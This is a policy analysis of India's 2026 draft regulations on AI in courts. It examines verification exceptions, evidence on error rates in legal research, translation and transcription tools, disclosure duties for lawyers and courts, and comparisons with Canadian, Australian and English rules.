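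Of the eleven permitted uses, legal research comes closest to the merits of a case, yet it has no check of its own. Mishra and colleagues at JNU object that the draft requires human oversight for a chatbot but not for legal research. They overlook the opening words of regulation 19(1), which put all eleven uses under the supervision and verification of nominated officers. Their complaint still has some force, because those words do not require a certificate or set a deadline for the check. The *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026), from the industry body DSCI, overstates the check by describing research output as subject to "judicial verification". Regulation 19(1) would allow a registry official to do the check, and a judge's duty to personally evaluate research they rely on would come from regulation 20(1)(c).

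Some other gaps are harder to defend. If software misses a name while anonymising a judgment in a sexual assault case, publication exposes the victim, and nobody can reliably undo that. A clerk could review such a judgment in a few minutes before it goes online. Accessibility services also overlap with transcription and translation. A deaf witness might follow the hearing through live captions, which don't need a certificate, although the official transcript of the same words does. Nobody can certify live captions before the witness reads them, but a court could keep a human interpreter on hand.

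### The presumption in favour of adoption

Regulation 16(1) requires every court to "actively seek opportunities" to deploy AI that demonstrably improves access to justice, reduces delay or makes administration more efficient. The presumption is in favour of responsible adoption unless someone proves otherwise. Under regulation 16(2), anyone who restricts or refuses to permit a tool must give written reasons, and the restriction must be reasonable and go no further than the concern requires. Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint", encourages courts to prefer active and responsible adoption when other things are equal.

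Suppose a High Court's AI Committee is considering a tool that transcribes lawyers' arguments well but does badly with witnesses who speak a regional dialect. The committee could not reject it out of general distrust of AI. It would have to record the dialect problem, and regulation 16(2) would favour a partial restriction, such as using the tool for arguments and keeping typists for testimony. The committee could approve the tool for everything without explaining why.

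Reddy, writing for the Takshashila Institution, welcomes this approach. He argues in his submission that the most pressing constraints on Indian courts are the backlog and the judiciary's limited administrative and technical capacity, and that AI is a way to relieve them. He also argues that the harm from adopting too little AI is as real as the harm from adopting it carelessly. Nobody files an incident report when a litigant cannot read the judgment in her own case for lack of a translation tool, so the harm from adopting too little is easy to overlook.

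Mishra and colleagues want a precautionary approach instead. They argue that whoever introduces an imperfectly understood system into the exercise of judicial power should have to justify it, whereas the presumption requires the people affected to show harm. That is hard for them to do, since a litigant rarely knows how a tool performs across thousands of cases. Mishra and colleagues would add an express no-harm principle for generative AI and turn regulations 16 and 17 into a policy goal for the committees, with no bearing on whether a particular tool is put into use. They also cite the Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which says that users should remain informed and in control of their choices.

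Their account is slightly too harsh. They say the draft requires written reasons for restricting AI but not for adopting it, which is true only of the eleven listed uses. A judge who prefers not to use an approved tool probably doesn't have to give written reasons either, because regulation 16(2) covers refusing "to permit" the use of AI, not declining to use it oneself. A High Court could still make a tool compulsory, as Kerala has done for recording testimony.

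The word "demonstrably" in regulation 16(1) could reconcile the two positions. A court has a duty to look only for tools with a demonstrated benefit, so it could reasonably ask a tool's supporters for evidence before applying the presumption in their favour. That evidence is thin. The JNU group notes that nobody has published an assessment of whether SUVAS, the Supreme Court's translation tool, or SUPACE, its research tool, achieved its objectives, or of how often either makes mistakes. The group also asks the committee to quantify the link between AI and a smaller backlog. The experiment that gave trial judges in Pakistan a chatbot offers some support for such a link, but a favourable trial of one use is not enough to support a presumption that covers eleven different uses.

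### The duty to check, and its two exceptions

Regulation 8(3) requires courts to treat AI output as advisory and to take "reasonable care" to verify its accuracy before using it. Supreme Court Observer notes that the draft gives little guidance on what reasonable care means. Checking a cited case should at least involve opening the judgment and finding the passage, since three of the six authorities in the Mumbai insolvency order were real judgments with invented paragraphs. It is much less clear whether an officer verifying a summary of a long file may check a few pages or has to read the whole file.

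There are two exceptions. The first allows the officer responsible for using a tool to waive verification if they record their reasons in writing. It covers any kind of output and sets no standard for the reasons, so a crowded list of hearings might be enough. The officer also does not have to show the reasons to the parties.

This exception would not have excused the errors that prompted the rules. Nothing in the Vijayawada trial judge's explanation suggests that she decided not to check her citations and wrote down why. The tribunal in Mumbai has given no public explanation.

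The judge could easily have qualified for the exception, however. If she had noted in the file that the tool was approved and that she had sixty other matters that day, she would have complied with the wording of regulation 8(3), and the four invented rulings would still have gone into her order. She would still have been accountable for the decision under regulation 8(1), and the order would have been open to challenge under the Supreme Court's July ruling on invented authorities. The exception therefore gives a careful judge almost no benefit, because she still faces the consequences of any errors she didn't have to check for.

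The exception is also hard to reconcile with the duty of independent evaluation in regulation 20(1)(c). Nobody may relax that duty, so a court would probably hold that the exception does not extend to legal authorities or evidence. The committee could prevent the dispute by stating this limit in regulation 8(3). The exception would then cover only harmless cases, such as a clerk's search for which of 300 files mention a particular village, when the clerk will open the files anyway.

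The second exception covers tools that courts use only for administrative functions. If the AI Secretariat, the office that supports each AI Committee, certifies that such a tool has "established reliability", its output counts as verified without anyone having to check it. This is sensible for software that copies a case number and a hearing date onto a standard notice. But the draft does not specify how reliable a tool has to be, or how the Secretariat should measure its reliability.

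Its scope depends on the definitions of administrative and adjudicatory functions. Recording evidence is adjudicatory, so a tool that transcribes testimony could never qualify. Preparing cause lists, scheduling hearings and checking new filings for defects are administrative, although a wrongly flagged defect can delay an urgent petition.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

How much checking is reasonable depends on how often a tool makes mistakes. There are no published figures for the Indian courts' own tools, so the best evidence comes from researchers' tests of other systems, mostly on American law.

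*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what AI models do when no suitable authority exists. Demir took passages from American judgments that cite an earlier case, removed the description of that case's holding, and had models choose the right holding from a list or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct. Six generative models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. These were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, and they could not search a database, so a good research tool should do better. The weakness still matters in court because a judge may ask for authority on a point that no court has decided, and the useful answer is that there is none.

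Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them chose a wrong holding in 30 per cent of the questions where no listed holding was right, but it also answered "none" in 26 per cent of the questions where the right holding was listed. When Demir accepted the best generative model's answer only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations fell by half, but more questions went to a person for review.

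Invented citations are a different error. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests to draft legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the drafts. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. About 25 per cent of citations were false with the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23 per cent with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so the last figure is no longer current, but the rise shows that a newer model will not necessarily produce fewer false citations. The true error rates were higher, because the study did not count real cases cited for points they do not support.

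That uncounted error is common. Demir cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

Specialist research products search a legal database before answering, which should reduce hallucinations, but an older study by Magesh and colleagues found them in 17 to 33 per cent of answers from such products. Those rates are per question, so they are not comparable with the share of false citations that Liu and colleagues measured. The companies behind the products included Casetext, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, according to *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026). The products have changed since that study, but in October 2026 an American federal court was still dealing with filings whose author had taken propositions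 from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) reviewed the main language models for Indian law and found that none checks whether its reasoning can be traced to real precedents.

Even a low error rate becomes a problem in a long document. If 1 per cent of a tool's citations are false, the chance that all 40 citations in a research memo are good is 0.99^40, or about 0.67. The memo therefore has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one false citation. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 per cent, the chance would be 93 per cent.

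The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, but they probably cluster in obscure areas of law, where a tool has little to draw on. Fewer memos would then contain an error, but those that did would contain several. All four citations in the Vijayawada order were false. Under the July ruling, one invented authority is enough to undo a judgment, so an officer needs to check every citation, not just a sample, even if the error rate is only 1 per cent.

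Courts could also use AI for that check, because Regulation 19(1)(d) lists citation verification as a permitted use. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and asking models to find them. The best system, GPT-5 with search tools, caught 84.4 per cent of the errors. That detection rate would cut the risk of an undetected false citation in the 40-citation memo, with its 1 per cent error rate, from about 33 to about 6 per cent. The system caught 95.2 per cent of altered quotations but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page references. The study's combined accuracy score also implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong, even though about a quarter of the citations in the test were false. In ordinary court papers, where false citations are rarer, an even larger share of warnings would be wrong, and an officer who gets used to dismissing them may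 dismiss a correct one.

### Translation

A useful measure of error in court translation in India would be the share of sentences whose legal meaning changed, but no such figure appears to exist. Researchers usually report a BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation. It penalises a harmless synonym as heavily as a serious mistake, so a court can use it to rank systems but not to decide whether to rely on one.

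Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, used this score for judgments in Mizo, the language of about 830,000 people in north-eastern India. After training on professionally translated judgments, their model's score rose from 20.31 to 27.47. It did worst, at 19.71, on sentences chosen for their legal terms, where mistakes also do the most harm. If "accused" is translated as "convict", to use the paper's example, a reader would think the trial had already ended in a conviction. The official translation projects leave Mizo out because it is not among the 22 languages listed in the Constitution, so its speakers often rely on unverified spoken summaries. A fair test of a Mizo tool would compare it with those summaries as well as with a professional translator.

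Translations into larger languages have similar problems. Many Supreme Court judgments open with the words "leave granted", meaning the court has agreed to hear a full appeal. When Justice K.V. Viswanathan had his first Supreme Court judgment translated into Hindi by AI, the phrase became "chutti swikriti", which means that a holiday has been approved, according to Bar and Bench's *‘Leave granted’ became ‘Chutti swikriti’* (2026). A Hindi reader would notice that mistake, but the "convict" error is more dangerous because the sentence still makes sense.

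Translation into English can affect the outcome of a case, because the higher courts work in English and may know a trial court's reasoning only through a translation. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Deplores Poor English Translation Of Trial Court Judgment* describes an appeal in which the judges complained that the English version failed to convey the meaning of the original, and said that "each word, every comma" matters. The report does not attribute the poor translation to AI, and human translators make such mistakes too. A checker therefore has to know both languages and the law, and compare the translation with the original.

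In March 2025, when fourteen High Courts were using AI to translate judgments, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, that AI translations require manual verification. Regulation 19(1)(c) would make verification compulsory, but it requires no signature or certificate, so a reader could not tell who had checked a translation or how thoroughly.

### Transcription

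Researchers measure transcription accuracy by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Results for Indian languages vary widely. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a November comparison of dictation software, found that Google's Gemini had an error rate of 3.1 per cent in Hindi, while another system failed on a quarter of the Hindi clips. A court that chose the wrong product would therefore get far worse results than the best published figure.

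Dictation is also easier to transcribe than a court hearing, where there is background noise and people switch between languages (*CourtNav*, 2026). *Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on recordings in all 22 constitutionally recognised languages, accepting alternative spellings to avoid overstating errors. The best systems got roughly 10 to 15 per cent of words wrong in controlled recordings and 27 to 34 per cent in audio from internet videos. The researchers chose the videos for their difficulty, so error rates for an ordinary hearing would probably fall between those two ranges.

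Some of the detailed findings are worrying for the recording of testimony. Even the best systems did much worse on utterances shorter than four seconds, and witnesses under cross-examination often answer in a word or two. The best system's error rate reached 67.4 per cent when people spoke very slowly, as a frightened or elderly witness might. Within Karnataka, the same system had an error rate of 18.2 per cent in Hassan, in the south, and 54.9 per cent in Koppal, in the north. A High Court that tested a tool only in its own city could miss such differences.

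Adalat AI, the company behind the tool that Kerala's courts use, has published its own research. *SCRIBE* (Manohar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) reports how accurately a model the company built transcribed legal passages that people read aloud. The word error rate was 19.3 per cent in Hindi, 38.2 per cent in Kannada and 44.5 per cent in Malayalam, Kerala's main language. Many of the errors were in punctuation or in words that a writer may correctly join or separate. Wrong ordinary words accounted for about 9 per cent in Hindi and 16 per cent in Kannada and Malayalam. The test used only about half an hour of speech per language, and the model may differ from the product in the courts.

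Manohar and colleagues argue that the kind of transcription error matters more than how many there are. A missing comma takes a typist a second to fix, but transcribing "Section 302" as "Section 307" ruins a legal document, because under India's old penal code it would turn murder into attempted murder. Their model made few mistakes with numbers, and these accounted for less than 1 percentage point of error in each language.

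They also observe that speech recognition is worth having only if correcting its text takes less work than typing. This applies to regulation 19(1)(b), which requires a Designated Officer to certify each transcript. If 10 per cent of the words are wrong in a day's testimony of 10,000 words, the officer has to find 1,000 errors, many of them plausible, and can find them only by listening to the recording. The certificate is the strongest check in regulation 19(1), but it could take up most of the time the software saves. An officer short of time might sign without listening, which is the automation bias that critics of the draft fear.

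### Matching the check to the risk

Reddy objects in his submission that the draft requires the same verification for all generative AI, whatever the task. Someone must check every citation, because an invented precedent can corrupt a judgment, but checking every line of a translated routine notice would be too expensive. He proposes full verification for output that bears on substantive rights, evidence or legal reasoning, and only a lighter check of the tool as a whole for low-stakes administrative communication. Regulation 12 already requires safeguards in proportion to risk, and he would add a cross-reference to regulation 19 so that officers could see which standard applies to each use.

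The second exception in regulation 8(3) already does part of this for certified administrative tools. Reddy would extend it to simple translations and transcripts, which a court might not classify as purely administrative. Mishra and colleagues also want the draft to sort permitted uses into administrative and adjudicatory, but they would apply human oversight uniformly to both. The two proposals could be combined, since a person can oversee a notice-printing tool by checking a sample of its output each month.

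A sample can also be used to define "established reliability". If the AI Secretariat checks 300 randomly chosen notices and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. That may be good enough for an acknowledgement of filing, but it is less reassuring for a summons. A court that sends out 100,000 summonses a year could still send up to 1,000 with a mistake, and someone who receives the wrong date may miss the hearing. For summonses, the Secretariat would need a larger sample, or a rule that a missed hearing has no consequences until a clerk has checked the summons.

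The example also shows the difficulty with Reddy's categories, which is that a routine document can have serious effects. The level of checking should instead depend on what happens if the output is wrong and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it. By that standard, an internal backlog chart needs very little checking, but anonymisation needs a full check even though it is office work, because a published name can't be withdrawn.

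### AI and the order of hearings

Regulation 19(1)(a) permits AI for cause lists, scheduling and "docket prioritisation", and regulation 19(1)(e) adds "judicial resource allocation". The order of hearings can matter almost as much to the parties as who wins. Someone in jail stays there until a judge hears the bail application, and a tenant may lose their home before a judge considers the request to stop the eviction. Which judges hear a case can also matter.

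In India, the Chief Justice, as "master of the roster", decides which judges sit together and which cases they hear. The Supreme Court recognised this position in 2018, in a case brought by the lawyer Shanti Bhushan. Eklavya Dwivedi, an Advocate-on-Record, discussed how AI-assisted listing would fit with this power in an interview with Supreme Court Observer. He said the power comes from the Supreme Court's rules and from convention, since the Constitution does not expressly grant it. He considers it unchecked and lacking in transparency, and thinks well-designed AI could help by scrutinising every case in the same way. When asked about the greatest danger of using AI in listing, he said he foresaw none.

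That is too optimistic, partly for a reason Dwivedi himself gives. Software that ranks cases by urgency relies only on the papers filed, and lawyers write them to favour their clients. He suggests that courts impose costs for inaccurate pleadings. But an accurate petition can still use whatever words move a case up the list, and experienced lawyers would soon learn them. A prisoner's handwritten application, which may not mention urgency, could end up near the bottom. Uniform scrutiny would then treat people in similar trouble very differently because their papers were worded differently.

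AI would not necessarily make the Chief Justice's power more transparent either. Someone has to decide how much weight the software gives to time in custody, the age of a case or the money at stake, and the draft would let the court keep those weights secret. Publishing them would let lawyers see why one case came before another. A court could assign cases to benches by drawing lots among the judges who handle that type of case, which requires no AI and is harder to manipulate.

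The draft makes no special provision for using AI to list or prioritise cases. Since it classifies listing as administrative, the AI Secretariat could certify a prioritisation tool under regulation 8(3), and no officer would then have to check its rankings before the court used them. But regulation 12(2) requires human review and independent oversight for applications that pose a higher risk to personal liberty. A court could reconcile the two regulations by certifying only the software that fits cases into time slots and prints the list. A registry officer would still review the ranking of urgent cases, especially low-ranked cases involving people in custody. The Chief Justice would keep the final say over the roster and could record a reason whenever the court departed from the published order.

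## What lawyers, parties and courts must disclose

Court officers would check the output of the courts' own AI tools, but they have no control over the tools that lawyers and litigants use. The Supreme Court of India's draft relies mainly on disclosure for those tools. Regulation 43 contains most of the disclosure duties, including the duty of courts to disclose their own use of AI to parties. Another duty is among the prohibitions in regulation 20, and one more is in the definition of generative AI.

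| Provision | Who must disclose | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 43(3) | A party or lawyer | Any use of an AI tool to prepare or submit a document, pleading or evidence, by a declaration or certificate at the time of filing |
| 43(4) | A party or lawyer, if the court asks | Which AI system they used, how much it helped, and how they checked its output |
| 43(5) | Any person | The use of synthetic data or information in a judicial proceeding |
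| 20(1)(h) | Whoever submits the material | That AI generated an output offered as an independent source of evidence |
| 3(1)(y) | Whoever files or produces the material | The origin of content made by generative AI, which must also go through central verification |
| 43(1) to (3) | The court | Its own use of AI |

### What lawyers and parties must declare

Regulation 43(3) sets no minimum level of AI use, so a lawyer would have to sign a declaration whether they accepted one improved sentence from a chatbot or had it write the whole petition. The declaration goes to the court, and the regulation does not require a copy for the other side. That is an odd omission, because an opponent has the most reason to look up a doubtful citation. In both the Vijayawada and the Mumbai cases, the losing side discovered the invented authorities.

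The follow-up power in regulation 43(4) applies to any "AI-assisted submission". A judge who only suspects that AI was used, like the one in Bombay who noticed green tick-boxes, might have to rely on the court's general powers to ask about it. A full answer could also reveal a lawyer's prompts, which may contain what the client said in confidence, and the draft does not address lawyer-client privilege here.

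Under regulation 43(6), anyone who submits a document that is fabricated, false, misleading or inaccurate because AI generated it bears full responsibility, even if they disclosed using AI, and cannot blame the software. The court may make whatever orders it thinks fit. The equivalent rule for judges is less strict because it includes the qualifier "palpably". Under the wording of regulation 43(6), an honest lawyer who files a slightly inaccurate AI summary is fully responsible, though a sensible court would treat that very differently from an invented judgment.

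Supreme Court Observer reads the draft as also requiring anyone who uses AI to check the material with reasonable diligence. Regulation 43 does not contain those words, so the duty would have to come from regulation 8(3). That regulation requires reasonable care over AI output "used in any Court" but seems intended for court officers.

The rule on synthetic data, regulation 43(5), covers audio, images, video and text that AI produces to resemble real data, such as an animation of a road accident. The definition includes data that AI has "modified" but excludes data collected directly from real events. It may therefore not cover security camera footage that AI has sharpened, even if the software generated part of a face. A party using such footage would still have to declare the sharpening under regulation 43(3).

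Regulation 20(1)(h) applies when someone offers AI output as proof in its own right, such as a chatbot's valuation of a disputed plot. It differs from regulation 43 mainly in that no Chief Justice could relax it. It requires only disclosure, so the judge would still have to decide whether the valuation is reliable. None of these rules would stop someone who fakes a recording to deceive the court, since that person would not declare it.

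### What courts must tell the parties

The scope of the court's own duty to disclose is less clear. Under regulation 43(1), the court must inform the parties in a timely and accessible manner when an AI tool "materially assists" in case management, document analysis or judicial administration in a way that may affect the proceedings. Regulation 43(2) extends this duty to all the uses that regulation 19 permits, including legal research. But the last part of regulation 43(3) requires a declaration of "any Court-initiated AI use in any Court process". This wording omits "materially", so it would cover even minor uses, such as filling in the date on a summons.

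A court could sensibly meet its disclosure duty with a standing notice for routine tools and a specific notice when it has used AI on a party's evidence or arguments. The court should give the specific notice before judgment, while the party can still object, which was not possible in Vijayawada.

Regulation 43 provides no penalty for a court that fails to disclose its use of AI. However, Regulation 20(1)(e) bans opaque or "undisclosed" AI systems from any court process that may materially affect a party's rights or liberty. A court that hid its use of AI in such a process would arguably breach that ban, and the party could then use the special complaint procedure for prohibited uses.

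### The stricter rule inside a definition

Regulation 3(1)(y) defines generative AI, but it also bars anyone from filing or producing content made with it without disclosing its origin and having it verified "through a designated centralised mechanism". Most other definitions in the draft only explain a term. A lawyer who read only regulation 43 would conclude that a signed declaration was enough. Mishra and colleagues want the committee to move such rules out of the definitions and into the main chapters.

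The mechanism is apparently the AI Content Verification Authority in regulation 44, although neither provision refers to the other. The Authority would oversee and operate verification "standards, tools and protocols" for generative content, which could mean an office that clears each document before filing or an online tool that lawyers run themselves. India could also end up with 26 of these Authorities rather than one, because the "Appropriate Authority" is to set it up, and the Apex Body and each High Court's AI Committee all qualify as one.

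The draft does not specify what the mechanism would verify. Checking whether AI wrote the text would depend on AI detectors. In November, Chief Justice Surya Kant warned lawyers and law students against relying solely on detectors to prove misconduct, according to The Pioneer's *CJI Surya Kant calls for AI disclosure rules, mandatory legal aid* (2026). Checking accuracy would require someone to open every cited judgment and possibly to judge whether the facts are true, which is the court's job.

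Checking accuracy would take a lot of staff, though the official totals allow only a rough estimate because they count pending cases, not the documents filed in them. If one in ten of the 56.4 million pending cases produced one document a year containing AI-generated text, there would be 5.64 million documents to check. At half an hour each, that would take 2.82 million hours, or about 1,760 people working 1,600 hours a year. If every case produced one such document, the courts would need about 17,600 people.

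Under the second assumption, the Supreme Court would need only about 29 of them, and most of the rest would have to work in the trial courts, which are already short of judges. Central verification is therefore realistic only with an automated citation checker, and a person would still have to review its false alarms. A lawyer seeking an urgent order without warning the other side would also have reason to worry about sending the draft to another office first.

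### The missing forms

Regulation 43(3) refers to two forms, Annexure I for parties and lawyers and Annexure II for courts. The Supreme Court AI Committee published neither, and the draft ends after regulation 57 on page 30. Mishra and colleagues ask the committee to publish the complete text and allow another round of comments on the forms.

The forms could settle much of what the regulation leaves open. Annexure I could require a single ticked box or a list of every paragraph in which AI was used. It could also require the lawyer to certify that the citations are real, which would be far more useful than a statement that AI was involved. It could list tools that nobody needs to declare, though a form that narrowed the regulation's plain words might be struck down if challenged.

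Another worry is that the registry, which can return defective filings to lawyers before any judge sees them, could use the declaration as a new ground for objection. The Chartered Accountants Association, Surat, whose members represent clients before tax tribunals, urged the committee to prevent this. In its submission, published by TaxGuru, the association said that the daily burden of the regulations falls most heavily on practitioners, who have no seat on the AI Committees. It also recommended limiting the mandatory disclosures, according to *CAAS Suggests Changes to Supreme Court’s Draft AI Regulations* (Saima, 2026).

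### A petition written overnight

These rules would be hardest to apply in urgent cases. Suppose the police detain a man in the evening and his sister finds a lawyer at midnight. The lawyer prepares a habeas corpus petition, which asks the court to make whoever is holding a person justify the detention. The lawyer uses an AI tool to translate the sister's written account from Marathi. A chatbot suggests precedents and drafts four paragraphs of legal argument, which the lawyer pastes in. The lawyer then runs the whole text through a grammar checker and files it at seven in the morning.

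The lawyer must declare that they used the chatbot. Because the petition includes paragraphs the chatbot wrote, regulation 3(1)(y) also requires central verification before filing. If the lawyer had used the chatbot only to find cases, then read them and written the argument unaided, only the declaration would be required.

The lawyer would also have to declare the translation, since the tool helped prepare a document for the court. The translation would need central verification if it counts as "new content". Modern translation software produces new text from learned patterns, but a court could reasonably find that a translation only restates what the sister wrote. Regulation 20(1)(h) should not apply, because the evidence is her account and the software is not an independent source.

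The grammar checker is the hardest of the three. The draft's definition of AI excludes "general-purpose software or digital tools", but not if the software is embedded with AI, augmented by it or functionally dependent on it. This exempts an old spelling checker that looks words up in a list but not one that uses machine learning, and the lawyer may not know which kind it is. Read literally, the definition could cover a word processor with a built-in AI assistant, and almost every document filed in India would then need a declaration. Mishra and colleagues would delete the exclusion because nearly all digital tools now include AI features. That would simplify the definition but require even more declarations. A minimum threshold in regulation 43(3) would be a better solution.

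The draft makes no exception for urgent cases. Supreme Court Observer notes that lawyers often prepare habeas corpus petitions within hours, and that the declaration could become either a formality or another ground for registry objections. A judge would almost certainly hear such a petition even without the right form, but it has to get past the registry first. If it had to wait for the verification office to open, the detainee could spend extra hours in custody because his lawyer had used a chatbot. A Chief Justice could use the power of relaxation in regulation 56 to let lawyers file petitions about personal liberty at once and complete the declaration later, but it would be safer to put that in the regulations.

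### The Advocates-on-Record's objection

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA) represents the lawyers who would sign many of these declarations. In its July submission, it asked the committee to drop regulations 43(3) and 43(4), according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. SCAORA called the requirement "unjustified" because the Advocates Act, 1961 and the Supreme Court Rules, 2013 already make advocates personally responsible for the accuracy of every filing. It also argued that routine disclosure would be impractical and could prejudice litigants or influence the judge.

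The fear of prejudice has some basis. In February a bench that included the Chief Justice called the drafting of petitions with AI "absolutely uncalled for", according to Supreme Court Observer. In April the Chief Justice warned newly qualified Advocates-on-Record against outsourcing their legal work to AI or other people, The Free Press Journal reported in *Chief Justice Of India Warns Advocates-On-Record Against Outsourcing Legal Work To AI*. A lawyer who heard these remarks may well hesitate to put a declaration on the first page of a client's petition. The draft does not require judges to ignore the declaration when they assess the merits.

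The argument from existing duties is weaker, because advocates already had those duties when invented judgments began to appear in petitions. SCAORA seems to accept that something more specific would help, because it proposes a different certificate. Advocates already provide a certificate with a Special Leave Petition, the usual way to ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal. SCAORA would have them also certify that they have personally verified every citation, precedent and statutory authority.

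This proposal would apply equally to a false citation from a chatbot, a careless junior or an old textbook, so nobody would have to decide whether a grammar checker is AI. The word "personally" is useful because an Advocate-on-Record may file a petition that another lawyer drafted. But the certificate should also cover the content of each authority, to catch invented paragraphs like those in the Mumbai order. It would also need equivalents for the trial courts and for people who argue their own cases. It does nothing about AI-generated evidence, for which disclosure is still worth having.

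Most of the submission urges much more caution in the courts' own use of AI. According to LiveLaw, SCAORA would keep AI out of functions that directly affect litigants until adequate safeguards exist, including administrative work such as listing urgent cases or identifying filing defects. It points out that the draft makes judges accountable for AI output without explaining how they could be when nobody can follow the system's reasoning. It also wants immediate audits of the tools already in use and more places for advocates on the governing bodies, and it questions the legal basis of the regulations. SCAORA's executive committee presented the submission to Justices Narasimha and Aradhe, and Justice Narasimha promised extensive deliberation on it in the coming weeks.

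### Rules in Canada, Australia and England

Canada's Federal Court has the rule closest to the Indian draft. Its notice to the legal profession, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires any document prepared for litigation that contains AI-generated content to include a declaration in its first paragraph. The declaration can cover the whole document or particular paragraphs, and serves only to notify the court and the other parties. The notice excludes AI that cannot create new content, such as voice recognition and document editing tools, according to Mondaq's *Updated Federal Court Notice on the Use of AI-Generated Content*. The lawyer with the overnight petition would therefore have to declare the chatbot there, but probably not a simple grammar checker. The translation would need a declaration too, because AI translations may be inaccurate, as then Chief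 Justice Paul Crampton told Schmitz (2025) in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*.

The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Use of artificial intelligence in IRB proceedings*, in force since 7 September 2026, covers content "created or materially changed by AI". The Indian draft lacks a threshold for disclosure and could use this wording as one.

Australian courts now put more weight on checking. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note* (2026), issued on 16 April, does not require a routine declaration for pleadings or written arguments. The court expects the person responsible to have confirmed that each authority exists and supports the point made, and to be able to explain how they used AI if asked. The note requires disclosure for some evidence, such as AI-generated images or AI summaries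 that a witness relies on for a statement of fact or an opinion. The disclosure goes at the start of the document and must state where and how the person used AI.

The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a direction of 29 May 2026, requires less disclosure than the Indian draft. Only expert witnesses must disclose their use of generative AI without being asked. Everyone must still verify their citations and "not only rely on GenAI" to do it. The direction's translation rule is stricter than the Indian draft's, because material in another language must go through a certified translator or interpreter. That gives more protection against mistranslated statements, but it would be a serious obstacle for an Indian lawyer working overnight.

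England and Wales have so far produced only proposals. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) opened a consultation on whether lawyers need rules for such use. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, lawyers would not have to declare AI use in pleadings or written arguments if a named legal representative takes professional responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, lawyers would have to declare that they did not use AI. Whittaker's *Court documents and AI* quotes the underlying principle, which is to require declarations essentially where AI has generated evidence the court is asked to rely on.

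In its consultation form, *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), the Civil Justice Council also asked whether people would prefer a specific declaration for other documents. Comments closed on 14 April. In late July, the Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report.

| Jurisdiction | Pleadings and written arguments | Evidence |
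|---|---|---|
| India (draft) | Declare any AI use; central verification of generative content | The same, with extra rules for synthetic data and AI output offered as evidence |
| Canada, Federal Court | Declare AI-generated content | The same, if prepared for the litigation |
| Australia, Federal Court of Australia | Only if the court requires it | Declare uses that could affect how the court treats the evidence |
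| Australia, Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia | Only on request | Experts must disclose; others only on request |
| England and Wales (proposal) | None if a named lawyer takes responsibility | Declare that AI was not used for trial witness statements |

### Whether declarations prevent false citations

As of early December 2026, no known study had compared false citations in courts with and without a declaration rule. The best available evidence is how often people comply with such a rule in Canada. Of almost 28,000 filings in the Federal Court in 2024, "only three or four" declared any use of AI, Crampton said in National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*.

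Crampton offered three explanations: lawyers were not using AI, did not know about the rule, or were deliberately ignoring it. The first cannot account for much of the gap. By October 2025, he told Schmitz that more than half the people at legal conferences raised their hands when asked whether they used AI, but very few declared it in court. Some of them may use AI at work without putting its text into filings, so the true rate of non-compliance is unknown, but it must be high.

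When the court updated its notice in May 2024, it promised to draw no negative inferences from a declaration. Compliance was still almost non-existent when judges appealed to lawyers on YouTube later that year, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*. A similar promise in India would be fair to litigants but might not persuade many lawyers to declare.

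Enforcement has depended on finding the errors by other means. In June 2025 the court ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 in costs personally for not disclosing AI use, its first such order. It learned of the AI use from two fake citations in the lawyer's written argument, so the rule added a penalty but did not prevent the fake citations. Crampton said the court would raise the amounts or start contempt proceedings if it had to.

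False citations have also continued elsewhere in Canada. In a June speech, Sookman (2026) listed recent decisions in which people had cited non-existent cases, including a paralegal before a workplace insurance tribunal in Ontario and several people representing themselves. The Federal Court's notice does not apply to the bodies that decided these cases, so they are not evidence of its effect. But a certificate that only advocates sign would miss false citations by paralegals and people representing themselves.

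A declaration could still work indirectly. Crampton hoped it would make the other side look more closely at the citations, instead of assuming that a case exists because a lawyer cites it. This requires the opponent to receive the declaration, which regulation 43(3) does not guarantee. Declarations also have to be rare enough to help the opponent decide which petitions to check, and they won't be if every lawyer with a modern word processor signs one.

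The Indian committee could avoid both problems by requiring a citation certificate with every filing, and AI declarations only for evidence and substantial generated text. The Chief Justice may favour a similar approach. In the November speech that The Pioneer reported, he asked CLEA, a legal education body, to draft model rules for disclosing "material use" of AI in legal work. His request has no legal force, and regulation 43(3) still covers any use of AI.

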